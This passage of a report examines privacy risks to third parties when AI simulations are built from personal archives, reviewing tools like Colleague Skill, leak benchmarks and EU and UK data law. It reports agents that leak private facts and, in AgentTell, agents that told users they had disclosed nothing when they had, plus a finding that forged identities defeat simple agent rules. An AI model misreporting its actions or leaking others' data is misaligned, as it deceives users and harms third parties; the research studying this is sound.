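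The formula assumes that contacts decide independently whether to build simulations, which is unlikely because people copy their friends. Suppose half the population belongs to circles where 3 percent build simulations and the other half to circles where 1 percent do. The overall rate is still 2 percent, but the average chance of being in a simulation falls to 88 percent. In the extreme case where 4 percent build simulations in one half and nobody does in the other, the average chance falls to 50 percent.

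The estimate that a person appears in 150 archives is low because it leaves out acquaintances. The archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used covered 2,949 people besides its owner. If as many people had kept messages from the owner, he would have a 95 percent chance of being in a simulation even if only one person in a thousand built one. Most of these archives would contain very little about him, however, so a high chance of appearing in a simulation doesn't imply much exposure. One simulation built by a close friend could easily reveal more about him than fifty built by acquaintances.

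### Restoring the missing half of a conversation

A builder could try to protect correspondents by deleting everything they wrote. Ebert, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tested how much a model can recover from the other side of the conversation. They ran the test because smart glasses may record only the wearer's speech to protect other people. They hid one speaker's lines and had a model write replacements, one line at a time.

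Human judges read short excerpts and chose whether the real line or a replacement by Anthropic's Claude fitted better, without knowing which was real. For written everyday dialogues, most judges preferred Claude's line in 32 percent of cases and the real line in 28 percent, with no clear winner in the rest. For transcripts of unscripted video chats, most preferred Claude's line in 40 percent of cases and the real line in 11 percent.

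But the replacements rarely matched what the person had said. Another model rated how closely their meanings matched on a scale from 1 to 5, and even with the most context, the averages were 2.6 for the written dialogues and 1.6 for the video chats. Showing the model the reply to the missing line raised the score for the written dialogues from 1.85 to 2.34. Ebert and colleagues also found that a model could write a good summary of a whole conversation from one side of it, without first restoring the missing lines.

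If Anna deletes her sister's messages and keeps her own, the sister's exact words are gone, but a reader may still infer roughly what she said from Anna's replies. Software that fills the gaps may also invent remarks that sound like the sister but that she never made.

A builder who has both sides of a chat has much less to guess about the other person. Anna could build a simulation of her sister from the sister's half of their chat as readily as she could build one of herself from her own half.

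### Colleague Skill and simulations of former partners

Many people in China tried this in 2026. Colleague Skill, the tool for simulating a coworker, appeared on GitHub on March 30. City News Service reports that within five days it gained more than 10,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, and that it spread from there to the social platforms Weibo, Xiaohongshu and Zhihu. According to its developers' technical report, *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by late May it had about 18,500 stars and its public gallery listed 215 skills from 165 contributors.

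The user enters a nickname for the colleague and uploads material about them, which can include chats from the office platforms Feishu, DingTalk and Slack, WeChat messages, email archives, PDFs and screenshots. A model turns this material into two text files. One describes how the person works, such as what an engineer checks first when reviewing code. The other describes how they express themselves and deal with people. An AI assistant then loads the files as a "skill", a folder of instructions it can follow when needed.

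If the simulated colleague's response seems wrong, the user can type something like "he would not say that", and the software records the situation, the wrong response and the user's correction. The colleague needn't be involved, so the simulation gradually comes to match the user's idea of him. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that corrections can introduce the user's bias and make disputed material look settled. They don't claim that a skill reproduces a person faithfully or improves anyone's work.

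Other developers soon adapted the idea to bosses, academic supervisors and former partners. A version called Ex-skill uses the WeChat history of a relationship to imitate the ex's way of chatting, including cold one-word replies. Zhang writes in the South China Morning Post that users upload chat logs, social media posts and photos to a package called Ex-partner.skill. NDTV reports that they then add memories of trips, eating habits, anniversaries and old arguments. One user joked online about being told by the simulation that "she never loved me" after uploading 20GB of screenshots and spending $300.

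In this case, the user is simulating his ex without her consent. He already had almost everything he needed on his phone, because she sent it to him while they were together. If she had built a simulation of herself, he would have been one of the third parties.

Colleague Skill now has a setting for relationships. Zhou and colleagues list simulation without consent and misuse of private chats among its risks. They recommend keeping the files on the user's device, deleting them on request and making publication optional. They also call for "explicit participation", but leave consent to a separate review. In the workflow they describe, the software never contacts the person whose messages it uses.

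Some employers have also built AI simulations of former employees. Caixin's *Chinese Firm Uses Employee Data to Build AI Worker* (2026) reports that the Shandong gaming company also trained its simulation on the former employee's decision-making habits. A coworker called the result "a bit dumb" and said it could follow only simple instructions. *Company Uses AI to Clone Departed Employees*, an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident-monitoring site, mentions several Chinese companies and says that some acted without explicit consent. Only the Shandong case has much public detail.

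A Chinese developer reportedly made a tool to help workers resist being simulated, called "anti-distill.skill", which rewrites work documents so that they look complete but contain little that a model could learn from. This could protect an employee who uses it before handing documents over, but it can't change messages that coworkers or an ex already have. Chinese government rules from July 2026 require companies to disable features that draw users into emotional dependence on chatbots (UTS (2026)). The rules may protect someone who can't stop talking to a simulated ex, but they do little to protect the real ex.

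### How personal archives compare with DNA

*Genetic Data Aren't So Special* (Kasperbauer and Schwartz, 2020) disputes the common view that genetic data pose a unique risk of identifying people. Archives support this argument, since a few remarks about family can identify a person whose name the builder has removed. But archives differ from DNA in other ways that affect which safeguards could work.

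| Question | DNA | Personal archive |
|---|---|---|
| Can editing cut the link to a third party? | Only by removing much of the data | Often for direct statements, less often for inferences |
| Can the content be false? | Rarely | Easily |
| Who is affected? | Biological relatives | Anyone the person knew, and sometimes their relatives |
| Do the data change? | Hardly at all | Yes, and old material goes out of date |
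| Did the third party write part of it? | No | Yes, if they were a correspondent |
| Does sharing benefit the third party? | Sometimes, through a medical warning | Seldom |

Editing works better on an archive than on a genome because much of the archive's material about one person is separate from the rest. For example, Anna can delete the buyer of her bicycle without harming the simulation. Removing a third cousin from her DNA is impossible because the stretches they share are part of her own genome, and people can often use neighboring positions to infer what she withholds. Removing her father from the archive would be more like removing the cousin. She could delete his name, but he would remain in her accounts of her childhood, and anyone who knows the family would recognize him. The 2025 survey on trustworthiness cites experiments in which anonymizing text before giving it to a model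 brought only limited gains in privacy.

Genetic records can contain errors, such as mixed-up samples or a mistake in a family tree, but personal notes can also be biased by the writer's resentment. Anna's notes about her father may be unfair, and her simulation could repeat them to relatives for years. A right to add a correction might therefore help him more than keeping the notes secret, whereas a relative exposed by an accurate DNA test has nothing to correct.

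DNA tests and archives also expose different people. A DNA test reveals more about close relatives than distant ones, so Anna's sister is much more exposed than a cousin. Exposure in an archive depends on what people wrote to and about each other, and a college friend may be more exposed than a brother. Anna can identify most of the people in her archive and has addresses or phone numbers for many of them, while someone who takes a DNA test has no such list of third cousins. An archive can also expose genetic relatives when a message mentions an inherited illness.

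A person's inherited DNA stays practically the same for life, but scientists keep learning to read more from it, so a genome that leaks today could expose relatives more in twenty years than it does now. Messages tend to reveal less as they age. Bagrow and colleagues note that what friends' data reveal about someone can become outdated once that person leaves a network, because people and friendships change. Outdated messages are less useful to a snoop, but they can make a simulation misleading. Anna's simulation could go on describing her sister as newly ill long after her sister has recovered.

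Someone whose messages appear in a simulation can object that it publishes her words, an objection a relative can't make to a DNA test. Anna's sister chose her phrasing for one reader, and a simulation that quotes it reveals how she talks about her illness as well as the fact that she has one. A builder can also use her messages to imitate her, as users of the ex-partner tools have found.

Finally, genetic tests and simulations differ in who benefits. If the sister's illness is treatable, a genetic test could help Anna or the sister's children find it early, so they may well want the result even if they never asked for the test. A simulation mostly benefits its builder and the people who talk to it. Anna's family may come to value her simulation after she dies, but her friend's child gains nothing from having dozens of photos in it.

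## What a simulation says and does about other people

Someone has to open the archive on Anna's laptop to learn her sister's diagnosis from it. Once her relatives can talk to the simulation, information can reach them in four ways. The simulation may repeat something from the archive, infer something nobody wrote down, or invent a memory about a real person. If it can send messages or save what users type, it may also pass information along without anyone asking.

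### Contextual integrity

A simulation can reveal things about other people without violating their privacy. Under contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, a disclosure violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. Whether it does depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and what conditions it was shared under.

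Suppose Anna's sister told only Anna and their mother about her diagnosis. If their mother asks the simulation how the treatment went, it can answer honestly without breaking a norm. Giving a cousin the same answer would break one, because the sister expected the news to stay among the three of them.

People decide what to tell whom all the time, mostly without thinking. This is harder for a simulation because its archive mixes messages from hundreds of settings, and it may have no information about who is asking. Turchin and Sitelew's 2024 sideload often answered questions without checking whether they were appropriate. At other times it generated thoughts such as "Why does Lisa ask me?" and "Probably I should not tell her about this fact." The sideload prints its thoughts next to its replies, so Lisa can read them too unless the builder hides them.

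### Recognizing who else is affected

A model has to recognize that material concerns someone before it can apply a norm about that person. *IDP-Bench*, from June 2026, tests this with 97 short invented scenarios about group photos, meeting notes, shared calendars and similar material. In each one, somebody is about to share something that exposes at least one other person. The researchers removed the last sentence of each scenario before giving it to eight open models, because that sentence explains what the others could lose.

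The questions have three levels. Seven questions ask for basic facts, such as who would receive the information and who else it affects. The next asks whether the data belong to several people jointly, and the last asks whether sharing them would be appropriate. The researchers put each question in five different wordings and had two models grade the answers. These are some of the results:

| Level | Question | Lowest model | Highest model |
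|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | What kind of information is it? | 44% | 76% |
| Facts | Whom is it mainly about? | 38% | 77% |
| Facts | Who else does it affect? | 54% | 80% |
| Facts | What would it reveal about them? | 48% | 95% |
| Shared data | Does it belong to several people? | 4% | 98% |
| Judgment | Is it appropriate to share it? | 60% | 96% |

Six of the eight models scored above 90 percent at identifying shared data, but seven scored below 74 percent at naming the other people affected. Naming them matters more for Anna's simulation. A model may correctly label a chat as belonging to both sisters but fail to list the younger sister's children among those affected by an inherited illness.

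The scores on the last two levels are hard to interpret because the right answer about joint ownership is always "yes" and the right answer about sharing is always "no". A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score for judgment. The two largest Qwen models scored between 91 and 96 percent there but gave wrong answers to more than a quarter of the questions about who else was affected, so they may just have been cautious. In Anna's simulation, such caution could mean refusing to tell her mother something her mother already knows.

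There are other reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. The model that wrote the scenarios was also one of the eight tested and one of the two graders, though the researchers reran part of the test with scenarios from a different model. All eight models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better.

### Repeating what the archive says

A model that answers questions about privacy well may still reveal private facts when it carries out a task. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten invented people. For each person, the model was given about 46 writing tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease, with about 147 facts about the person in its prompt. To label which facts belonged in which messages, the researchers had GPT-5 answer as three types of people, from very private to unconcerned about privacy, and kept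 only the labels on which all three agreed.

The violation rate is the share of facts that appeared in a message where they didn't belong at least once in five attempts at each task. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that a message included. GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, 15 percent, but included only 44 percent of the necessary facts. Qwen-3 32B included 58 percent and had a violation rate of 69 percent. GPT-5 included 57 percent and had a violation rate of 25 percent. These models are all old now.

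Leaks become more likely with use. GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1 percent after one task, 9.6 percent after 40 tasks, and 25.1 percent when the researchers ran each task five times. If a fact has a one in a thousand chance of coming out in each session, it has about a 52 percent chance of coming out at least once over 740 sessions, which is about as many as the Kiriluk simulation held in less than a month.

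Many of the leaks were on topic. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82 percent of the financial facts the office needed, but also leaked 14 percent of those it didn't need. If an aunt asks Anna's simulation how the family is doing, the reply should probably mention the sister but leave out her diagnosis.

The test's profiles describe the user, and it doesn't separately measure leaks about friends and relatives, which limits what it shows about simulations. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also criticizes the published dataset for missing a large part of its labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. But Fu, Qin and colleagues found similar problems in the newer *CI-Work*, with violation rates between 15.8 and 50.9 percent when frontier models did simulated office work.

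Training can make a model more or less likely to disclose private information. *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (Schneier, 2026) highlights research in which models were trained to reason about contextual integrity on only 700 invented examples. The models then disclosed much less and did their tasks as well as before. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model for helpfulness can lead it to mention private matters, such as an inheritance dispute, in a visa application. A builder who fine-tunes a model on chat logs could cause the same problem without noticing.

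### Inferring what nobody wrote

A simulation can also reveal things that no single message contains. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 288 invented cases. In one example, a user asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment and mentions its booking code in another session. A third session contains a public directory that lists the code as a counseling program at a particular clinic. Together, the sessions show where the user will be on that date and why.

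The researchers then gave the model an ordinary task, such as writing a packing list, and told it not to volunteer private facts. They counted a case as a disclosure if the model stated the whole connection in at least two of three attempts. With the full history in the prompt, a small model disclosed the connection in 22.9 percent of cases. With each of six memory systems that fetched at most five items at a time, the rate was between 5.9 and 13.9 percent. A retrieval system may therefore be safer than the very long prompts that Turchin and Sitelew prefer, partly because some clues never reach the model. A stronger model would be better at connecting the clues but also at following the instruction, so its rate could be higher or lower.

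Anna's relatives can also ask the simulation directly. If a cousin asks whether he should get tested for any illness in the family, the simulation might infer the answer from the name of a drug, a hospital visit and a remark about a grandmother.

Turchin noticed that his sideload could connect facts from different years faster than he could. It once traced his interest in transhumanism back to events in kindergarten, a connection he had never made. Using Anna's notes about her father, a simulation of her could form a theory about his behavior that she never held, and her relatives would hear it in her voice.

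### Inventing memories about real people

When the archive has no answer to a question, a language model may make up a plausible one. Turchin and Sitelew's sideload sometimes confused or invented names even though its instructions contained the right ones. It also made up memories of vulgar acts, which they attribute to stereotypes about men of Turchin's age and background. These errors became rarer during 2024, and current models probably make even fewer.

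Turchin and Sitelew describe a mode for deliberately expanding the list of facts about a person by having the model predict new ones. The predictions were plausible but generic. If a builder saved them without checking, an invented quarrel with a brother would look just like a real one.

Contextual integrity doesn't cover the harm from invented claims well, because they don't disclose private information. If Anna's simulation describes her father hitting her, and he never did, it hasn't revealed any secret of his. But relatives know the simulation draws on Anna's diary, so they have reason to believe it, and after her death they can't ask her.

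凤凰网's *死后用AI克隆体代替自己陪家人 外国记者实测后把全家吓毛了* (2026), an article that a user posted on a Chinese news portal, describes a reporter who made a clone of himself with a service from the Los Angeles company StoryFile. The clone invented details of his life and described his habit of calling cats with a whistle as a part-time job. He added it to the family group chat, where his relatives found it cold and unsettling, and later deleted it. This is a secondhand account of one family, but it suggests that people who know someone well may quickly reject a poor likeness.

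Lee, Ma, Kim and Yoon showed 20 people eight imagined scenarios about AI clones and asked how the clones would affect their sense of self and their relationships. UBC Computer Science's *AI cloning* (2023) announced their paper, and Yoon summarizes the answers in UBC Magazine's *AI clones made from user data pose uncanny risks*. Participants feared that a clone could exploit or displace their identity, a fear the researchers call "doppelgänger-phobia". They also worried that being copied would make them less of an individual.

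A third concern, "living memories", is about people who talk to a clone of someone they know. The clone might misrepresent that person, or users might become too attached to the clone, and either could change the real relationship. The participants were reacting to stories, so the study can't show how often any of this happens. None of the three concerns covers the people a clone talks about.

### Acting and learning without being asked

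Turchin and Sitelew's ideal sideload would be free to start conversations and earn money online. A simulation with that much freedom can reveal private information about people without being asked a question. Suppose Anna's simulation has access to her email and organizes a birthday dinner. It might tell twelve relatives that her sister can't come because she is in treatment.

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) found leaks like this in a commercial product. In June and July 2026, they told five AI assistants about invented users and then checked what the assistants stored and revealed. In a test where Google's Gemini sent emails, 59 of 83 facts about the user reached the recipient at least once, and the overall leak rate was 31.9 percent. The conversations that led to the emails didn't contain those facts, which included the names of family members, a mother's maiden name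 and a user's estrangement from family after coming out as gay. The test used adversarial techniques, so ordinary requests might draw out less.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that disclosed emails to someone other than its owner. One email contained a secret about a woman named Natalie, who was not involved in the request.

An agent's actions can reveal private information even when its messages don't. Anna's simulation could reveal her sister's illness by sending flowers to a cancer ward. *AgentTell* (2026) examines agents that use a web browser on someone's behalf. For example, an agent that registers a user through a particular congregation's page reveals the user's religion. In 34.5 percent of the 4,663 sessions with a leak, the agent told the user it had disclosed nothing.

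A simulation that saves its conversations, as Kiriluk's does, also collects new information. If a cousin tells Anna's simulation on Monday that he is getting divorced, the simulation may mention the divorce to his mother on Tuesday. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found this problem in assistants with shared memory, where information from one person stayed available in conversations with others. Jarin and colleagues found that assistants also stored facts that nobody had asked them to remember. Specific questions revealed about 21 percentage points more of the facts than the assistants' memory pages showed, and the assistants still revealed some facts after the researchers had deleted everything.

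Research on these problems mostly concerns people who deal with the assistant directly. Chen and colleagues counted 123 roles that other people played in the risks they reviewed, and only 8 belonged to people whose information was merely in the data. The cousin's wife, who has never spoken to the simulation, would have this kind of role.

### What the controls miss and what they cost

Turchin and Sitelew suggest a rule in the prompt that bars discussion of politics, sex and family life. This keeps the simulation from answering many direct questions, but private facts also come up under other topics. If someone asks a simulation of Anna why she canceled a holiday, it may answer that her sister needed surgery. Mireshghallah and colleagues tried increasingly strict privacy instructions on GPT-5 and found that violations fell, but the answers also became less complete because the model gave less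 information overall.

Turchin and Sitelew acknowledge that "Limiting the sideload reduces its fidelity." That loss matters a lot because family is much of what relatives want to talk about. They also recommend labeling the facts file as fiction and adding a few absurd claims, so that the person can deny anything in it. This may help someone who has written about their own tax fraud, but it does little for a friend whose secret gets out.

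Editing the archive beforehand is more reliable against repetition, because the model can't reproduce a message it doesn't have. It works less well against inference, because the editor has to find every clue to the sister's illness, and each may look harmless alone. Yang and colleagues removed only the connecting clues, such as shared identifiers, and left the sensitive details in place. In some cases this changed whether the full connection appeared in the model's output. An editor might therefore protect the sister by removing a few links between messages, which would preserve more of the archive than deleting every mention of a hospital.

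Editing can also lead the model to make things up to fill the gaps. If Anna removes every mention of her father and a niece asks about him, the simulation may describe an invented father. Anna could tell it to decline such questions, but a refusal can look suspicious too.

An output filter, which checks each reply before the user sees it, can easily catch phone and passport numbers, but stories are harder to catch. The assistants that Jarin and colleagues tested had a similar weakness. They cited a privacy or safety policy in 31.3 percent of cases involving identifiers such as phone numbers, but in only 4.8 percent of cases involving preferences. Gemini's emails leaked 10 percent of the identifiers and nearly everything in several other categories.

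A filter that uses a language model could judge the meaning of a reply, but somebody would have to give it a list of what to protect, and that list would be a record of other people's secrets. The list also couldn't include inferences that nobody has made yet. To stop the simulation from making things up, the filter would have to block everything the archive doesn't support, which would remove much of the small talk that makes a simulation lifelike.

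Actions need a check too, and *AgentTell*'s results suggest that the agent's own assurances aren't enough. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) presents GAAP, a system that tracks private data and stops an assistant from sending it to outside services until the user approves. GAAP could have stopped the email about the birthday dinner, but it would ask Anna, not her sister, for permission to disclose her sister's treatment.

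Limiting who may ask about each topic comes closest to contextual integrity, because it takes the recipient into account. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) includes a test case about a mother arranging school support for her son, with a list of who may learn each protected fact. Only the boy's occupational therapist may learn of his second diagnosis, only the mother's lawyer may learn the details of her divorce, and nobody may learn that his previous school suspended him. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes checking the audience before any memories reach the model. Then the diagnosis would not be in the prompt when the cousin asks. Anna's mother could still talk about it, so this preserves more fidelity than a ban.

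However, someone has to write the lists. Anna could write them for a few dozen sensitive facts, but could hardly do so for ten years of messages. The simulation would also need a new list whenever it learned a secret from a user. The system must also establish who is asking. Zhang and Yang (2025) found in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* that false identities and forged consent could defeat simple rules, while strict identity checks were much more robust.

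Some builders want strangers to talk to their simulations. In Fast Company Middle East's *I met my AI twin—and now I'm in an existential crisis*, a reporter describes interviewing the AI version of Sam Kececi before meeting Kececi himself, who is building a company that makes such twins. A simulation open to everyone can safely contain only information that everyone may hear. A family group chat has a milder version of this problem, since each reply reaches several people at once. Chen and colleagues cite research in which models leaked more information in group conversations than in comparable private ones.

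Limiting who may question the simulation can help Anna's sister, who mainly cares about who finds out. This helps Anna's father much less, because he disputes the claims about him in the notes. He would probably least want his own relatives to hear those claims, and Anna built the simulation for them.

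## What present law gives to people who appear in someone else's simulation

Two kinds of law could help the people in Anna's archive. Data protection law regulates the use of information about living people, so it can protect anyone a record is about. Likeness law restricts copies of someone's face, voice or personality, and it mainly protects the person being copied. Data protection law therefore covers far more third parties, but it exempts people who use data for purely private purposes, as many builders do.

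In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI "patchy and confused". In *A Private Law Framework for Personal AI Replicas*, Jurcys, Kozuka and Fenwick (2026) similarly find the rules on simulations of people fragmented and underdeveloped.

### Records about more than one person

The European Union's main data protection law is the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Britain kept it after leaving the EU, as the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation*, and has since amended it, notably through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The rules below are the same in both places unless noted.

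Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data, and a processor is a company that handles data on a controller's instructions.

The same information can relate to several people. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's exam script were personal data about both the candidate and the examiner. The court's test was whether the content, purpose or effect of the information links it to a person. By that test, the message about the diagnosis is the personal data of Anna's sister, who wrote it and is its subject. If the illness is inherited, the message arguably relates to her children as well.

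Taking out names doesn't usually change this, because the law covers anyone who could realistically be identified. But in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court held that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient who can't realistically reverse the codes. A company that received Anna's archive with codes instead of names might use this argument. It would probably fail for the sister, since the messages show who she is, but might succeed for the buyer of the bicycle. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package.

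Deleting the archive after fine-tuning doesn't take a simulation outside the law either. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting that data is insignificant. As an example of a model that isn't anonymous, the Board gave one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to mimic their voice. For the same reason, a model trained to talk like Anna presumably wouldn't be anonymous, and the people she talks about would keep their rights over it.

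### The household exemption

The GDPR doesn't apply when someone uses data in a "purely personal or household activity". Its preamble lists correspondence, keeping addresses and social networking as examples, and excludes anything connected to a job or business. Someone who builds a simulation within this exemption has no duty under the GDPR to inform the other people who appear in it, consider their objections or delete their data on request.

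Courts have read the exemption narrowly. In the late 1990s, Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, used her home computer to make web pages about herself and 18 colleagues without asking them. She described their jobs and hobbies, and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working half time for medical reasons. She took the pages down when some of them objected, but prosecutors still charged her. In 2003 the Court of Justice, applying an older law with the same exemption, ruled that the exemption covers private and family life and clearly doesn't cover publishing on the internet to an unlimited audience. It also held that the remark about the foot was health data.

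The *Ryneš* case (2014) concerned a Czech homeowner who put a camera under his roof after someone repeatedly broke his family's windows. The camera filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. The court held that filming a public space isn't purely a household activity, even when the purpose is to protect a home. Without the household exemption, Ryneš needed a legal justification for filming, and the court noted that protecting his property and family could be one.

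*Ryneš* concerned a camera that filmed a public footpath. An archive of private messages is much more like a diary, so the ruling probably doesn't affect a simulation that stays in the family. A 2018 ruling on Jehovah's Witnesses is more relevant. Preachers had taken notes on people they visited without telling them, and the court refused the household exemption, partly because the preachers shared some of the data with their congregations.

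In a 2020 Dutch case, a mother asked a court to make her own mother remove photos of the grandchildren from Facebook and Pinterest. The court couldn't establish that only family and friends could see the photos, so it applied the GDPR and ordered the grandmother to take them down, with a penalty of €50 for each day she delayed, up to €1,000. None of these rulings sets a number of users above which a family project stops being private, but the Dutch one suggests that a builder should be able to show who has access.

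### What a controller owes to third parties

A controller needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. Consent is only one of them, so even a company doesn't automatically need permission from all 300 of Anna's correspondents. The usual alternative is "legitimate interests", which requires the controller to have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against those of the people in the data, with particular care if they are children. A wish to preserve a person's memories could well count as a genuine interest. Using dozens of photos of a friend's child would be harder to justify, because the simulation would work nearly as well without them.

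Under Article 14 of the GDPR, the controller must also inform people whose data it got from somebody else. It must tell them, among other things, who is using their data and why, what kind of data it is, and where it came from. It must do this within a month, or sooner if it contacts the person or passes on the data before then.

A controller need not inform people when doing so is impossible or would take "disproportionate effort". The preamble lists the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards in place as factors to consider, and the 2025 Act moved them into the main text of the UK law. A controller who relies on this exception must still protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information.

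Regulators don't always accept that the effort is too great. In 2019, Poland's data protection authority fined Bisnode, a company that had collected data on several million business owners from public registers. Bisnode emailed the owners whose email addresses it had and put a notice on its website for the rest, but the authority pointed out that it also had postal addresses or phone numbers for many of them. A Warsaw court later set aside the fine but upheld the duty to inform people who were still in business. By this reasoning, a company with Anna's contact list would struggle to justify not writing to her sister, though it could more easily justify not contacting the former flatmate's cousin, whose number no longer works.

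If Anna herself is the controller, the exception may not cover the people who wrote to her. They sent her their messages directly, so the messages arguably fall under Article 13, which applies to data collected from the person concerned. The EU version of that article has no exception for disproportionate effort, and the UK added one in 2025 only for research and similar purposes.

If the controller relies on legitimate interests, people who learn they are in a simulation can object for reasons specific to their own situation. The controller must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds that override their interests. The sister wouldn't have to prove the simulation had harmed her, and if her objection succeeded, she could also have the data erased.

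People can also have their data erased if the controller had no right to use it or no longer needs it. The controller must normally tell anyone it passed the data to about the erasure, which would matter for a system like the Kiriluk simulation, where two AI companies handle each reply. But the right does not apply where the use is necessary for freedom of expression, and a builder could argue that a simulation is a form of autobiography.

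Anna's father may care more about the right to correction. The controller must correct inaccurate data, and people can have incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement of their own. This right works better for facts than for opinions. If the simulation produces a false claim that he hit Anna, that claim is inaccurate personal data even though a model made it up. In 2025, the campaign group noyb filed a complaint of this kind with Norway's regulator after ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian man that he had murdered two of his children. If Anna's notes describe her father as cold, that is her opinion, and the most he could expect is to have his own account placed next to it.

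### Sensitive facts that nobody stated

Some information gets extra protection, including genetic data and data about health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion and political opinions. A controller needs a special reason to use it, and legitimate interests aren't enough. For a simulation, the main possible reasons are that the person has explicitly consented or has clearly made the information public themselves. A company that acts as a controller would therefore need the sister's explicit consent to use her messages about the diagnosis.

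The extra protection also covers facts that someone could infer from other data. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and the authorities published parts of the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. In 2022 the Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that the name was sensitive data because publishing it could indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation. The ruling matters for third parties because the name also exposes the partner, who filed no declaration. In 2024 the court treated an online order for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though it was only probable that the customer would take them.

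Read literally, these rulings would cover much of Anna's archive. Any clue from which a model could infer her sister's illness might count as health data, so more messages could qualify as models improve. Companies can reasonably object that nobody could get explicit consent for every clue in ten years of messages. The rulings haven't settled how likely or obvious an inference must be before it counts.

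The Digital Omnibus proposal would ease this problem for AI developers. It would let them keep sensitive data that remains in a dataset despite their attempts to avoid it, if removing it would take disproportionate effort and they prevent it from appearing in the output. It would also confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests, but would give people an unconditional right to object, which is stronger than the present one.

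### Anna at home, with a company, and online

Suppose Anna runs the simulation on her own computer and lets only her family and close friends talk to it. This is probably a household activity, which is exempt from the GDPR, so her sister, her father and the child's parents have no data protection rights against her. The sister may have other claims that don't depend on the GDPR, such as misuse of private information in England. The exemption also covers someone who simulates an ex on their own phone for their own use, so the ex has no right under the GDPR to have the simulation deleted.

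If Anna pays a company to host the simulation, the exemption covers Anna but not the company. Under its preamble, the GDPR still applies to those who "provide the means" for household activities. The sister's protection depends on what the company does with the archive. A company that only follows Anna's instructions and does nothing else with the data is a processor. It has to keep the archive secure, but informing third parties and handling their objections are the controller's job. Anna would be the controller, and she is exempt, so nobody may be required to tell the sister anything.

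If the company uses the archive for its own purposes, however, such as training its other models, it becomes a controller for that use. It then has all the duties described above, including getting explicit consent to use the diagnosis. This depends on what the company actually does, whatever its contract with Anna says. Third parties therefore have more rights against a company that exploits the data than against one that merely stores it. That is a sensible way to treat the company's own conduct, but it leaves the sister without protection from what the simulation tells her relatives.

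If Anna puts the simulation on a public website, she becomes a controller herself, like Lindqvist. She would need a legal ground for including each person, and explicit consent or another special reason for including sensitive facts. Her best defense would be freedom of expression. EU countries must provide exemptions for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary work, but the exemptions differ by country. The UK exemption requires her to reasonably believe that publication is in the public interest, and a detailed account of her sister's treatment is unlikely to qualify.

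An employer that builds a simulation from a former employee's chat logs can't use the household exemption. Everyone who wrote to that employee has rights against the employer, at least if it operates in Europe.

### When someone in the archive has died

The GDPR protects only the living, and *From bones to bytes* (Cunneen, Anand-Finn and colleagues, 2025) found that the EU's AI Act gives the dead no rights either, though EU countries may pass their own rules. Denmark has extended data protection to ten years after death, and France lets people leave instructions about their data. Chinese law goes further in one respect by letting close relatives view, correct and delete a dead person's data for legitimate reasons of their own, unless the person arranged otherwise.

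The death of the simulated person doesn't affect the rights of living people in the archive. If Anna dies and her brother-in-law continues the simulation as a public website, her sister can still object. If the sister dies first, her rights end, and her diagnosis is protected only to the extent that it reveals something about her living relatives' health.

### Britain's proposed law on digital twins

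Likeness law could fill part of the gap left by the household exemption, because it covers the copying of a person wherever that happens. The closest British proposal is the UK Parliament's *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026), which the Labour MP Chi Onwurah introduced on September 9. Her main target is technology companies that model their users to predict their behavior and sell advertising. She calls this "stealth-twinning" in her press release (Chi Onwurah MP, 2026).

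In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, a three-page outline, Onwurah defines a digital twin as a digital replica or representation of an individual that simulates their appearance, thinking or both. It has characteristics such as speech, knowledge, personality, values or preferences. This definition covers every simulation discussed so far, including those that only produce text. Creating a digital twin would require the explicit consent of "the individual concerned", to the standard that the UK GDPR sets for sensitive data. Children under 13 couldn't consent. The outline suggests exemptions, such as for educational research and for the dead.

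When Anna simulates herself, she is the individual concerned, so the bill would require nothing from her sister or her father. It would help someone whose ex or colleague had simulated them. Its exemption for the dead would exclude projects like the Kiriluk simulation, and its research exemption might exclude a study like that of Wellyanto and colleagues.

The definition could still cover some third parties, perhaps by accident. Chi Onwurah MP expects it to include any model that contains people's preferences. If it does, a detailed entry on Anna's sister in a sideload's facts file might count as a twin of her. Under almost any reading of the definition, Miller's model of his group chat would need the consent of all five friends, because it simulates each of them.

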